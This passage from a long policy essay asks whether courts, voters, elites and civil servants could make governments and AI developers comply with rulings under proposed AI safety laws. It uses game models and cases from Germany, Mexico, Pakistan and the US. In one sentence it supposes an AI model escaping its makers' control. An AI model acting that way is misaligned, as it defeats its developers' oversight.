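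Congress and judges can make these orders work better. A statute could require specific tests by a fixed date and make a named official certify the results, which would give the judge someone to summon. The judge could appoint a special master, an outside expert who monitors compliance for the court, as a judge in Utah did with the CIA in 2015. A special master who understood AI evaluations could tell the judge whether the department needed three more months. That would make it riskier for the department to give a false excuse, though it would not provide more inspectors.

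Courts have much more power over a company that disobeys them than over an agency. In the 1970s a judge set a fine of $150,000 a day, about 5 percent of IBM's average daily earnings, to make the company hand over documents. IBM apparently complied once its appeals ran out. When the Russian investment group Alfa refused to honour an agreement with the Norwegian telephone company Telenor, a judge fined it $100,000 a day, with the fine set to double every month. Alfa gave in after twelve days.

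Fines do not always make companies obey a court. The medical company Biolitec went ahead with a merger that a judge had forbidden and let its fines reach $160 million before the courts capped them at $70 million. The people who controlled the Turkish telephone company Telsim refused to transfer shares even when threatened with a fine of $1.7 billion. Both disputes involved businesses with owners or assets abroad. A frontier developer with its offices, customers and data centres in the United States would find it much harder to keep defying a court.

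A judge who ordered such a developer to withdraw a model or let inspectors in could set a fine larger than the profit from refusing. Sovereign immunity would not protect the company, and the judge would not have to supervise an unwilling agency. But somebody has to sue first, and under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, only the US attorney general and the states that Commerce has allowed to opt in could ask for that injunction.

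## Public support for courts as a reason to comply

A court can make a company obey by fining it more than it would earn by refusing. Courts have nothing comparable to use against a government, yet governments carry out most of the rulings against them. Political scientists often explain this by pointing to voters. If enough people respect the courts, a government that ignores a ruling will lose votes, so it may comply to avoid that. The best-known version of this idea, called public enforcement, is Georg Vanberg's model in *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany*.

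### When evading a ruling pays

Suppose a court has ruled against a government, which can carry out the ruling or evade it. In simplified form, the government evades only if

G > p × C

G is what the government gains by evading, such as keeping a policy it wants. C is what it loses electorally if voters turn against it for evading, and p is the chance that they do. That chance is the probability that enough voters notice the evasion, multiplied by the probability that they care once they notice. *Transparency and Judicial Deference* (2004), a chapter of Vanberg's book, links noticing to the transparency of the dispute and caring to the court's public support.

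This example uses invented numbers to show how the terms interact. Suppose that G and C are measured in percentage points of the vote at the next election, and that the government would lose 5 points in a real backlash.

| Court order | Gain from evading | Chance voters notice | Chance they then care | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a popular AI model offline | 2 | 90% | 80% | 3.6 | Obeys |
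| Publish an appendix to a safety test | 0.5 | 5% | 80% | 0.2 | Evades |
| Take the popular model offline, when most voters want to keep it | 2 | 90% | 30% | 1.35 | Evades |

The government obeys the first order because it would lose 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 = 3.6 points by evading it and gain only 2. It would gain only a quarter as much by evading the order about the appendix, but it evades that one because hardly anyone would notice. A little publicity would be enough to make it obey, since the chance of voters noticing only has to rise above 12.5 percent. Publicity doesn't help in the third row, because almost everyone can already see that the government is ignoring the court and most of them approve.

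Judges can make the same calculation before they rule. Vanberg's main finding is that public opinion, the interests of the governing majority and the transparency of the political environment all strongly influence what a constitutional court decides. Schroeder (2022), in *Pushing Boundaries*, works out when a court would back down. Suppose judges think a law is unconstitutional but don't know whether lawmakers would obey them. If they uphold the law, they lose *a*, the value they place on getting rid of it. If they strike it down and lawmakers defy them, the law stays in force anyway, so they lose both *a* and *k*, the damage to the court's standing. They therefore gain from striking it down only if the chance of defiance is below *a* / (*a* + *k*). If the damage to the court's standing would be three times as bad as leaving the law in force, the court upholds the law once the chance of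 defiance exceeds one in four.

Lawmakers can make a court less likely to strike down their laws by appearing ready to defy it. Schroeder studied German federal laws passed between 1977 and 2015 that the Constitutional Court had reviewed, and found that the court struck down fewer of them when lawmakers had dismissed credible advice that their law was unconstitutional. In the worst case, judges come to expect defiance from everyone and stop ruling against the government. A count of disobeyed rulings would then be zero even though the courts no longer constrained the government.

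### Germany and Mexico

Germany ought to be an easy case for public enforcement of court rulings, because its Constitutional Court has strong and stable public support. Vanberg's main case study of compliance, as summarised in Staton's *Judicial Policy Implementation in Mexico City and Mérida* (2004), is Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's attempt to persuade voters that particular decisions could be disobeyed. The attempt seems only to have increased opposition to his position, and he accepted an unusually unfavourable ruling.

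Later governments were more successful at evading the court. In August 1995, it ruled that Bavaria could not require a cross in every public elementary classroom. Chancellor Helmut Kohl called the decision "incomprehensible", more than 30,000 people protested in Munich, and a campaign collected over 700,000 signatures. That December, the Bavarian parliament passed a new rule under which every classroom still has a cross. If parents object for genuine reasons, the principal must seek a compromise that respects the majority's wishes as far as possible. This case belongs in the third row of the table because the ruling was widely known in Bavaria and much of the public wanted the state to get around it.

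The rules on party funding are closer to the second row. In 1992 the court struck down a fixed payment to every party with at least 2 percent of the vote. Parliament replaced it in 1994 with a bonus of 0.30 marks for each of a party's first 5 million votes, which gave the larger parties 1.5 million marks each and had much the same effect. Fifteen Social Democrats refused to vote for the new law and the federal president delayed signing it, but it became law. The large parties all gained from the bonus, so none of them had much reason to make it an election issue.

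Vanberg also describes how Congress evaded a 1983 Supreme Court ruling that a single house could not veto an agency's decision, because that requires a law. Over the next ten years Congress put similar vetoes, usually exercised by committees, into more than 200 new statutes. Probably very few voters knew what a legislative veto was. Vanberg chose these cases to show that evasion happens, so they can't be used to estimate how often voters prevent it.

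Staton tests the theory more directly by comparing two Mexican politicians from the same party, the PRI. In August 2000 the Supreme Court ordered President Ernesto Zedillo to give Congress records of a bank bailout. A fugitive banker had claimed that some of the rescued loans had illegally paid for the PRI's 1994 campaign. Zedillo's administration had withheld the records for more than a year, but he ordered their release within hours of the ruling.

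The following spring the Supreme Court ruled against Víctor Cervera, the governor of Yucatán. A federal tribunal had appointed a council to run the state's coming election, and Cervera had refused for months to fund it. PRI activists kept the council's members out of their building, and for a while the state had two rival councils. The court gave Cervera until April 16, 2001 to carry out the tribunal's decisions. He released the money on April 28, a month before the vote.

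Journalists covered both disputes heavily, and anyone could tell whether the records or the money had arrived. The court was about equally popular in both, with 50 percent of Mexicans approving of it and 52 percent of Yucatán respondents rating its conduct in the Cervera dispute as good. Staton argues that the two men differed in what they stood to lose by defying the court. Zedillo was leaving office and couldn't lose another election, but he wanted people to remember him as the president who brought Mexico democracy. Cervera had no such reputation to protect. Among likely voters, 73 percent of PRI supporters rated his behaviour as good and 8 percent as poor, while 68 percent of supporters of the main opposition party, the PAN, rated it as poor. He had also presented the dispute as a defence of Yucatán against the capital, and nearly 38 percent of people in the state thought it should be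 independent.

Staton concludes that voters can be willing to defend a court but unable to hurt the politician who defies it. Many people in Yucatán noticed Cervera's defiance and disapproved, but most of them would not have voted for his party anyway. In the model, p was large but C was small.

Two cases cannot settle much, and Staton acknowledges gaps in the evidence. The Yucatán poll took place a week after Cervera had paid, when voters may have been more forgiving. Zedillo may also have obeyed because he believed in the rule of law. The PRI then lost the governorship in the May election, so Cervera may have underestimated the political damage from his defiance, although his party might have lost anyway.

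Even Cervera eventually obeyed the court. According to an interview Staton conducted, all but three of the noncompliance cases Mexico's Supreme Court investigated in the 1990s ended in compliance. The usual problem was delay, as it has been in American immigration cases since 2025.

### What people think when they learn of noncompliance

Publicity could also backfire. People who learn that officials often disobey judges may decide that this is normal, a danger Parrillo saw in publicising violations. Some evidence comes from Colombia, where people can ask any judge for a *tutela*, a quick order that protects a constitutional right, for example by making an insurer pay for medical treatment. In *Public Reactions to Noncompliance with Judicial Orders*, Carlin and colleagues (2021) tracked a set of these orders to estimate how often officials and others failed to carry them out. They then told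 people this rate in three online survey experiments, with samples matched to the national population.

Respondents found the rate of disobedience highly unacceptable, and mitigating circumstances did little to soften that judgement. So learning about disobedience doesn't by itself make people tolerate it. But respondents' reactions also depended on what they had expected beforehand, which may be bad news for the United States. *A Majority of Americans Believe that Trump Does Not Usually Follow Court Orders*, by the progressive polling group Navigator Research, suggests that one more ignored order would surprise few people. The experiments also measured opinions, not votes, and a person can find something unacceptable and still vote for the official who did it.

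In a German experiment reported in *Evaluating Excuses*, Driscoll, Krehbiel and colleagues found that people were slightly more sympathetic to officials who blamed noncompliance on a lack of resources than to those who objected to a policy on principle. This gives an agency that dislikes an AI safety order another reason to say that it has too few engineers to comply.

### When voters oppose the ruling

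The model assumes that voters who notice noncompliance will want to punish it, but this is often false for rulings of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which decides human rights cases against Latin American states. By 2017 the court had closed 29 of its 218 judgments against states, or 13 percent, after confirming that the state had done everything required. This figure understates compliance, because one judgment usually contains several orders. Parente (2019), in *Past Regret, Future Fear*, coded each order separately for all rulings through 2014 and found that states had fully complied with 47 percent of the orders. States were much more likely to pay compensation than to provide services to victims or make changes to prevent the abuse from recurring.

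Many of the cases involve crimes by soldiers under past dictatorships. Some voters would rather leave the past alone, and much of Latin America still trusts the army. Parente therefore tested whether leaders behaved differently when they needed the public more, because an election was close or a coup was more likely. Leaders under this pressure were more likely to comply where people distrusted the military and less likely to comply where people trusted it. An approaching election had no such effect in cases that did not involve the military.

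Elections therefore make a government follow its voters, whether or not they agree with the court. Krehbiel reaches a similar conclusion about unpopular courts. According to PoliSciData's *Scrutiny Weakens Courts?*, a summary of his 2021 article, public awareness undermines such courts by putting electoral pressure on governments to resist them.

### Whether Americans would punish a president

Large majorities of Americans say that presidents should obey the Supreme Court, including more than three-quarters of each partisan group in the Marquette Law School Poll (2025). *Americans Continue to Agree* (2026), by the advocacy group States United with the pollster YouGov, reports that 68 percent of Republicans and 91 percent of Democrats agreed in June 2025 that Trump should respect the Court's rulings. Support was lower, particularly among Republicans, when the question was about courts in general.

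Agreeing with a principle in a survey is easy, and support was weaker when Verasight asked about votes in *A slim majority of Americans would not vote for officials defying the Supreme Court* (2026). In March 2026, 55 percent of Americans said they were unlikely to vote for an official who had refused to follow a Supreme Court decision, including 36 percent who said very unlikely. A quarter were neutral. The question left out the official's party, which would be the first thing most voters knew in a real election.

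Survey experiments test the model more directly because they change one fact and measure the effect. Amanda Driscoll, Jay Krehbiel and Michael Nelson ran several in the United States, Germany, Poland and Hungary during the Covid-19 pandemic, and discussed the results with Matt Grossmann (2025) in *Can judicial review stop a lawless executive?* Respondents read about an executive who was pressing ahead with a public health measure, such as fast-tracking a vaccine that had not cleared the normal approval process. That example is similar to releasing an AI model that has skipped a required test. The researchers randomly varied whether the constitutional court had endorsed the measure or struck it down.

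In the United States and Germany, people supported a measure less when the court had struck it down. In Poland and Hungary, where governments had brought the courts under political influence, the ruling made no such difference. Whether respondents valued the rule of law also mattered. The study varied the executive's party too, and sharing a party with the executive did not cancel the effect.

They repeated the research in the United States in early 2025, after Trump had returned to office, and the results were less encouraging. Trump lost no support among Democrats by ignoring a court, because they already opposed what he was doing. He could lose support only among Republicans, and Nelson said that few of them get upset when Trump challenges the rule of law. Overall, ignoring a court had a modest effect on his support. Similarly, the people angriest about Cervera's defiance in Yucatán already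 supported the other party.

In an American experiment by Montgomery, Rogol and Fleming, respondents became more supportive of noncompliance after reading that an executive from their own party was offended by recent Supreme Court decisions and was threatening to ignore future ones. Respondents also voted at higher rates for candidates who ignored a decision that had harmed their party. For those voters, C is negative, and the government gains votes by disobeying.

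The two sets of experiments probably had different results because they involved different disputes. A pandemic measure can annoy people in any party, whereas a ruling that harms one party encourages people to side with their own. AI could become either kind of issue. Both parties have supplied sponsors for the federal safety bills, which suggests that opinion has not yet divided firmly along party lines. A president could change that quickly by describing a safety order as a hostile judge's attack on his supporters, as Cervera turned a dispute over an electoral council into one about Yucatán's independence.

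Courts also need to look independent for this to work, and the trend is discouraging. Approval of the Supreme Court fell from 54 percent in March 2025 to 42 percent in April 2026, then recovered to 46 percent in May, according to the May Marquette Law School Poll. In July, 54 percent of adults said the Court was going out of its way to avoid rulings Trump might disobey (Marquette Law School Poll, 2026). If they are right, the justices are behaving like the cautious court in Schroeder's model.

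The July poll also gives the theory some support. Approval of the Court was 74 percent both among Republicans who thought it usually ruled for Trump and among those who thought it rarely did. Republicans are the voters whose disapproval would hurt him most. However, district judges would issue most orders under an AI safety law, and Republicans are less willing to say that Trump should obey courts in general. Driscoll told Grossmann that early results from the team's next project suggest that the public also responds to lower courts.

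Timing weakens the effect further. Trump cannot run for president again, so voters can punish only his party's candidates at the polls. The November 2026 midterms are over, so voters will not choose a new Congress or president until November 2028, and Staton warns that public enforcement may break down if voters have short memories. A president in his last term may still care about his reputation, as Zedillo did, but that favors compliance only if he wants to be remembered for obeying the law.

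### Whether voters would notice an ignored AI order

Public support for AI safety rules can conflict with public support for obeying courts. Suppose the Commerce Secretary suspends a model under the FRONTIER Act, the developer challenges the order, and a federal court in Washington sets it aside as arbitrary. The government ignores the ruling and keeps the model offline. Voters who are afraid of AI might applaud the government for defying the court, just as many Bavarians did when their schools kept the crosses.

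When a court instead orders the government to enforce a safety rule, public support for courts and public support for AI rules both favour obedience, but they may come from different people. Someone who wants AI rules may trust the president to decide how to apply them, and someone who respects judges may think the rules are a mistake. Few people in either group are likely to choose a candidate on this issue alone. In the model, support for AI rules matters only if it changes the votes of people who would otherwise support the government.

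The public would also have to notice that the government had disobeyed. If the government ignored an order to take a popular chatbot offline, millions of users would know. If a court ordered an agency to publish an audit and it released forty blacked-out pages, a journalist could see that text had been withheld but not what it said. Compliance with an order to inspect a model before release would be even harder to check from outside, because only the agency and the developer would know whether the inspection was thorough. If the developer used the model only inside the company, the public might not know that it existed.

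Staton's figures suggest how uneven press attention can be. A search of the website of *La Jornada*, a national newspaper, found 1,305 articles on the bailout fund in 2000 and 587 on Cervera in 2001. It found at most 29 on another politically important Supreme Court ruling, about charging interest on unpaid interest. A dispute about how an agency tests AI models would probably also get little coverage, at least until an accident drew public attention to it.

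People who notice must also be convinced that they are looking at evasion. It was easy to tell whether Zedillo had handed over the records. But an agency that withholds most of an audit can say that it is protecting trade secrets or keeping dangerous information from terrorists, and sometimes this will be true. Most voters could not tell, and many would take their own party's word for it. Legalistic noncompliance, in which officials claim to be obeying, therefore works especially well against technical orders.

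Engst, Grundmanns and Gschwend (2021) argue that constitutional judges can make a dispute more transparent by issuing readable press releases, which help the public monitor what the government does next. But *No Public, No Power?* (Sternberg 2019), a study of the German and French constitutional courts, found that judges adapt their wording to the risk of noncompliance and to their own public support. Clear wording puts pressure on a government, while vague wording can hide noncompliance that the court expects and cannot prevent. It would help if an AI order named one document, one official and one date, so that a reporter with no technical training could check whether the agency had obeyed.

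Some courts have also begun to track compliance with their own orders. In *Publicity and Compliance in the Colombia Tutela*, Gauri and Staton (2015) designed a randomised trial based on such tracking, to test whether health providers would comply better with *tutela* orders if they expected the public to learn what they did. An American court could keep a public list of compliance with its orders in AI cases, and Congress could require agencies to report missed deadlines.

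Such measures would work best on small, dull orders. The government in the example gained only half a point by hiding the appendix, so a slightly higher risk of exposure was enough to make it obey. The measures would do much less if the White House believed that obeying would make the country lose its lead over China, because it might then accept a large electoral loss. In either case, someone has to explain to voters what happened. For a technical order, that will usually be an opposition politician, a company or a former official.

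## Coordination among elites as a limit on defiance

Most voters would never hear that the government had ignored an order to publish an AI audit, but the people it deals with every day probably would. A president needs legislators to pass budgets, lawyers to defend his policies, investors to buy government debt, and companies to supply chips and software. If enough of them withheld their help until the government obeyed, it would have to give in even if voters didn't care. Elite coordination is this kind of joint resistance by people and organisations whose cooperation a government needs. It is hard to achieve because anyone who resists alone suffers for it and changes nothing.

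### Weingast's game

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models the problem as a game in which a ruler can abuse one group as long as the others do not join it in resisting. The version here is simplified, and its numbers are invented.

Two groups, A and B, each start with 8 points. The ruler abuses A, for example by ignoring a court order that A has won. Each group then decides whether to resist, and loses 1 point if it does. The ruler backs down only if both resist. If he doesn't back down, A loses 6 points. B loses nothing yet, but a ruler who has succeeded once has an even chance of doing the same to B later, which is an expected loss of 3 points.

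| | B resists | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | A 7, B 7 | A 1, B 5 |
| **A gives in** | A 2, B 4 | A 2, B 5 |

An outcome is stable if neither group could do better by changing only its own choice. Joint resistance is stable because A's payoff would fall from 7 to 2 if it gave in, and B's from 7 to 5 if it stayed out. Having nobody resist is also stable, because resisting alone would lower A's payoff from 2 to 1 and B's from 5 to 4. Both groups prefer joint resistance, but neither can bring it about alone. A ruler who expects joint resistance has no reason to try the abuse, so he keeps within the limits out of self-interest. Weingast thinks democratic stability depends on limits that rulers have an interest in keeping.

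This result depends on B's fear that the ruler will turn on it next. If B were sure that would never happen, it would get 8 points by staying out and only 7 by helping A, so it would never help.

B must also believe that others will resist. With these numbers, B gains from resisting only if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that A will too. That condition is easy to meet with two groups but harder with more. Suppose stopping the ruler takes B and five others, who decide separately. If each of the five is 80 percent likely to join, the chance that all of them do is about 33 percent, just short of what B needs. If each is 95 percent likely, the chance is 77 percent and B joins. A small increase in everyone's confidence can therefore lead groups that would not have resisted to resist together. A clear line provides that confidence, because each group can see that the ruler has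 crossed it and can expect the others to see it too.

Weingast applies the game to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s Charles II purged his Whig opponents from town governments, and the Tories mostly went along. James II then turned on the Tories as well, and in 1688 leaders of both parties invited William of Orange to intervene. The Bill of Rights that followed listed things a monarch could not do, so that there would be less disagreement in future about whether a monarch had broken the rules.

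In Poland in 2015, it was harder to say which side had broken the rules. Before losing an election, the governing party had filled five seats on the Constitutional Tribunal, including two that would fall vacant only under the next parliament. The new government cancelled all five appointments and chose its own judges. The tribunal held that three of the original five were valid, and a few days later it ruled against several of the government's changes to the tribunal. The government refused to publish the second ruling in the official journal. Its supporters could argue, with some justification, that the previous governing party had broken the rules first.

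### What a court ruling adds

A government that wants to avoid joint resistance has reason to keep the line between compliance and defiance unclear, and legalistic noncompliance does this well. When an agency releases forty blacked-out pages and says it has complied, a legislator may suspect evasion but doubt that anyone else does. If each of the five other groups independently has a 60 percent chance of seeing the pages as evasion, the chance that all five do is about 8 percent.

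A court ruling can reduce this doubt because it is public, and everyone who reads it knows that the others can read it too. Dragu and Polborn's *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (2013) makes a similar argument about statutes. If administrators all know the gist of human rights law, and know that their colleagues know it, they can better predict who else will refuse an order to violate it.

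The original court order is often not enough to coordinate elites, because the dispute is about whether the agency has obeyed it. A second ruling that the agency has disobeyed is a more useful signal, so a contempt finding may be worth having even if the judge never collects a fine. When higher courts stop a contempt inquiry, as D.C. Circuit panels did over the El Salvador flights, they spare officials from punishment and leave everyone else without an agreed account of what happened. A two-to-one decision also lets each side cite a judge.

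### Pakistan, 1947 to 2023

In Pakistan, lawyers, journalists and opposition parties joined forces to defend a court. In March 2007 General Pervez Musharraf, the president and army chief, suspended Chief Justice Iftikhar Chaudhry. Earlier military rulers had packed the courts without provoking large protests. This time people demonstrated across the country, and in July the Supreme Court reinstated Chaudhry. In November Musharraf declared an emergency and replaced about 53 senior judges. The protests continued after he left office, and the new civilian government restored the last of the judges after a protest march in March 2009.

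Between 1947 and 2023, the Supreme Court and its predecessor issued 415 rulings in politically important cases, meaning cases about changes of government, constitutional amendments, or the accountability of legislators, ministers and the army. Only 32 date from before 2009, and 10 of those went against the government. The table shows how the government responded to rulings against it from 2009 onward, judging from the Court's follow-up orders, official notices and press reports.

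| Period | Rulings | Against the government | Fully obeyed | Partly obeyed | Not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2013 | 248 | 244 | 143 | 90 | 11 |
| 2014–2023 | 135 | 36 | 25 | 5 | 6 |

Public support may have mattered mainly by making the judges bolder, as Schroeder's model of cautious courts would suggest. The usual interpretation is that it made the government obey until 2013, when the support faded, but the figures fit that only in part. The government ignored 5 percent of adverse rulings before the support faded and 17 percent afterward, yet the share it fully obeyed also rose, from 59 to 69 percent. The number of rulings against the government changed much more, falling from about 49 a year to fewer than 4.

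The counts are also not quite comparable over time. From 2005 they include interim orders that the Court put on its website, while earlier counts cover only judgments that scholars had already discussed. One long dispute can produce many interim orders, which inflates the jump after 2009.

The Court's allies also helped it enforce a ruling. In 2009 the Court struck down an amnesty for politicians and told the government to write to the Swiss authorities, asking them to reopen corruption cases against President Asif Ali Zardari. Prime Minister Yusuf Raza Gilani refused, and in 2012 the Court convicted him of contempt. The speaker of parliament would not start disqualifying him, so opposition parties went back to the Court, which ordered his disqualification. The next prime minister sent the letter. By contrast, when the Court began contempt proceedings against Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif in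 1997, his supporters stormed its building and the proceedings stopped.

The opposition parties that helped had an obvious interest in removing a prime minister. Kureshi (2025) argues in *To Reinforce or Replace* that the Court's interventions between 2009 and 2019 weakened elected institutions and created openings for a military-backed party. High compliance with a court is good for the rule of law only if the court uses its power well.

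The pattern extends beyond Pakistan. *How Courts Survive Democratic Backsliding*, an October 2026 article in the Journal of Democracy, examines 25 cases in which elected leaders undermined democracy. Judges kept their independence only where lawmakers, protesters and international bodies were prepared to protect it.

### Courts and the survival of democracies

Staton, who compared the two Mexican politicians, later worked with Reenock and other political scientists on whether courts help democracies last. In *Can Courts be Bulwarks of Democracy?* (2018), they used data on countries from 1900 to 2016 and found that governments sometimes disobey even fairly independent courts. They also tested whether constitutional protections for judges, such as life terms or secure salaries, make courts more independent in practice. They compared countries that adopted a protection with similar countries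 that did not, before and after the change, and found no clear effect. But each protection had only 6 to 18 adoptions, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

One model of why courts might matter even though governments disobey them is a game between a leader and the supporters he depends on, such as his party. The leader takes a step that would normally break the rules and says an emergency requires it. He knows whether that is true, but his supporters do not. They can accept the step or fight him.

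Suppose that governing normally is worth 1 to the leader, getting away with a power grab is worth 3, and a fight is worth 0.5 on average. Supporters must then fight 80 percent of the time to make a false claim of emergency no better for the leader than governing normally. Now suppose that a court strikes down the claim, and that defying the ruling lowers the leader's payoff by 0.5 whether or not supporters fight. Supporters then need to fight only 60 percent of the time, because the ruling also deters the leader.

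Weingast's game suggests that a court ruling helps groups resist together, whereas in the model by Staton and colleagues it lets them resist less often. The two are easier to reconcile if we consider what harms a leader who defies a court. Staton and colleagues mention protests, lost votes and falling foreign investment, none of which comes from judges. If defiance does the leader no harm, adding a court to their model changes nothing.

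In this model, deterrence also restrains leaders who face a real emergency. A president who halts an AI model without legal authority because it is escaping its makers' control looks, from outside, much like one who halts it to punish a company he dislikes. A court that deters the punishment may therefore also deter the emergency response.

The model also implies that a democracy can remain stable despite some disobedience, and that attacks on the courts themselves, such as purges of judges, are more dangerous. In 2018 this was an untested prediction. The finished book, also called *Can Courts Be Bulwarks of Democracy?* (2022), argues that courts calm conflict among elites partly by encouraging leaders to take fewer steps that look unlawful. But independent supreme courts in Chile in 1973 and Honduras in 2009 clashed with presidents and gave coup plotters a legal justification. *How Courts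 Undermine Democracy* (2026) blames much of the damage that courts do on selection rules that let one person or group choose the judges.

The survival of democracy is a very coarse measure of whether AI safety law would survive. A country could hold free elections for decades while its government ignored every order to publish an AI audit.

### Who would have to resist over AI

An American president who ignored an AI ruling would still need help from several groups, all of which have something to lose.

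| Group | What the government needs from it | What it could lose by resisting |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators of the president's party | Budgets, confirmations, protection from impeachment | The president's endorsement, and perhaps their seats |
| Judges | Warrants, rulings in the government's own lawsuits | Authority, if officials ignore them again |
| Law firms | Acceptance of its authority, and recruits for its legal jobs | Security clearances, clients with federal contracts |
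| Investors | Loans to the Treasury, money for data centres | Profits from AI |
| Cloud and chip companies | Computing for agencies and the military | Contracts, export licences, tariff relief |
| Frontier developers | Models for agencies and the military | Contracts, and ground to rivals that cooperate |

Law firms have already faced something like Weingast's game. In 2025 Trump signed orders against several large firms that had represented his opponents or employed people who had investigated him. The orders threatened the firms' clearances, their access to federal buildings and their clients' contracts. Four firms sued, and all won in district court. More than 500 firms signed a brief supporting one of them, but few of the largest did. Nine firms instead made deals with Trump, promising about $940 million of free legal work, though he had issued an order against only one of them.

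In the simple game, fear of being next gives B a reason to help A. The nine firms were probably afraid of being next too, but they could make deals to protect themselves, an option the payoff table leaves out. AI companies could do the same. A chip company needs export licences from the Commerce Department, which the 2026 bills would also put in charge of AI safety. If the company protested that the department was ignoring a court, it would be criticising the agency that decides whether it can sell abroad.

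Legislators of the president's party have the most power, since a handful of them can block a budget in a closely divided chamber. In September 2026, though, most Republicans were following Trump in rejecting calls for AI regulation. Investors, unlike the other elites, can punish a government without coordinating. After Trump announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025, investors sold US government bonds to protect their own money, and he paused most of the tariffs within a week. But defying a court order on AI safety might well raise the value of AI companies, in which case investors would reward the defiance.

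### The legal risk of acting together

Frontier developers should find it easier to coordinate than most groups because there are so few of them, but competition law makes coordination risky. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the whole industry to cooperate on slowing AI development for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed an antitrust suit in federal court in California.

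Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the four named plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that a joint slowdown makes subscriptions worth less than they would be under competition. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* says the plaintiffs treat the public exchange itself as the agreement. That may be hard to prove, since rivals can say similar things on the same day without agreeing to anything. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

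Amodei had anticipated this problem and, in his essay, asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who has criticised the AI companies, had already said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

The antitrust risk would probably depend on how the companies resisted. Under a doctrine the Supreme Court developed in the 1960s, competitors may lobby together and jointly ask a court to enforce a law. Jointly refusing to sell to the government until it obeyed a ruling would be much riskier. In 1990 the Court ruled against about 100 Washington lawyers who had stopped taking new cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees, even though the lawyers said better pay would protect their clients' rights. AI developers might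 fare better because they would be demanding obedience to a court, not more money. But they would find out only after a long lawsuit, and companies that lose private antitrust cases pay three times the damages.

The Justice Department also enforces antitrust law. An administration ignoring a court could investigate the companies that joined forces against it and leave its allies alone. An antitrust waiver like the one Amodei wanted would have to come from the same government the companies might need to resist.

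### Companies that prefer an unenforced law

AI companies may welcome non-enforcement, which is a more basic objection to relying on them than antitrust. Suppose B in Weingast's game is a developer, and the abuse is the government's refusal to apply a safety statute that protects the public. Non-enforcement is worth 3 points to the developer because it avoids audits and delayed launches. Staying out is then worth 8 points instead of 5, more than the 7 from resisting, so joint resistance is no longer stable. The developer might still fear retaliation in a later dispute, but the calculation already includes that risk.

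A developer may want every company to obey a safety law, and object only to obeying it while its rivals do not. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research. If they meant it, enforcement against everyone would solve a problem they could not solve alone. But public statements are easy to make, and employees do not set company policy. A government could also break up a coalition of companies that support enforcement by quietly exempting them one at a time, because each would lose its reason to complain once it was exempt.

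Retaliation gives the companies a better reason to stand together, because any of them could be the next target. But after the Pentagon won its appeal over Anthropic, lawyers suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products.

If the executive doesn't enforce an AI safety law, the company most likely to protest is one that has already paid for its audits and whose competitor skips them. Meta and Snap had a similar grievance when the government let TikTok stay online in breach of the law, and neither sued.

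## Whether civil servants can refuse, and what AI in government changes

A company can keep quiet when the government fails to enforce a safety law, as Meta and Snap did over TikTok. Officials find it harder to avoid taking a side, because one of them has to decide whether to carry out a court order. Bureaucratic autonomy is the ability of officials to follow the law when their political superiors want otherwise. Judges have so little power to penalize an agency that few rulings would have much effect without this autonomy.

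### How officials give a ruling its effect

Suppose a court orders the Commerce Department to publish an AI safety audit. The Justice Department lawyer who defended the case hears of the order first. She can lose her licence for lying to a judge, so a Commerce Secretary who wants to fake compliance needs a lawyer willing to sign a false statement to the court. The records officer who posts documents will probably obey without thinking about it, because posting them is routine and refusing would take an explicit instruction, which leaves a trace. Parrillo found that officials facing contempt fear disgrace, and that fear affects both the lawyer and the records officer.

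Specialists matter more when a court orders an inspection than when it orders the release of documents. Many officials can redact a document, but only people who know how to test a frontier model can write an inspection report that would convince a judge. Few people have that skill, and most of them could earn far more at an AI developer. A secretary who wants a sham inspection has to persuade one of them to sign the report.

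The civil service statute gives federal employees some protection by forbidding punishment for refusing an order that would require them to break the law. But an employee who is wrong about the law may be fired for disobeying. A clear court order removes most of the uncertainty about what the law requires. The uncertainty returns when officials claim to comply with the order while evading it. For example, if a court orders an agency to publish a document, a superior can produce a memo arguing that releasing forty blacked-out pages satisfies the order.

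### Refusals since 2025

In February 2025 the Justice Department told Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney in Manhattan, to drop corruption charges against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. She resigned instead, and at least six other prosecutors in New York and Washington also resigned before the department found a lawyer to sign the request to dismiss the case. Judge Dale Ho dismissed it permanently that April, although the department had wanted to keep the option of reviving the charges, which would have given it a hold over the mayor. The resignations did not save the prosecution, but the judge could see from them that something was wrong with the request.

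In April 2025 Erez Reuveni, an experienced immigration lawyer at the Justice Department, acknowledged to a judge that the government should not have deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia. The department suspended him the next day and soon fired him. He then filed a whistleblower complaint alleging that Emil Bove, a senior official, had told lawyers before the deportation flights to El Salvador that they might have to defy the courts. Bove denied telling anyone to violate an order, and the Senate confirmed him as an appeals judge that July.

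Officials who resign on principle can also make it harder for the government to obey court orders, because the people left to carry them out may be too overworked to do so. By July 2025, more than half of the roughly 110 lawyers in the office that defends federal policies in civil suits had left or planned to leave. In January 2026, several senior prosecutors in Minnesota resigned over the Justice Department's handling of a fatal shooting by an immigration agent, as detention cases were flooding their office. The next month Julie Le, a lawyer on loan from ICE, told a judge how hard it was to get the agency to correct its violations. She said she wished he would hold her in contempt so that she could get a full day's sleep. The government ended her assignment.

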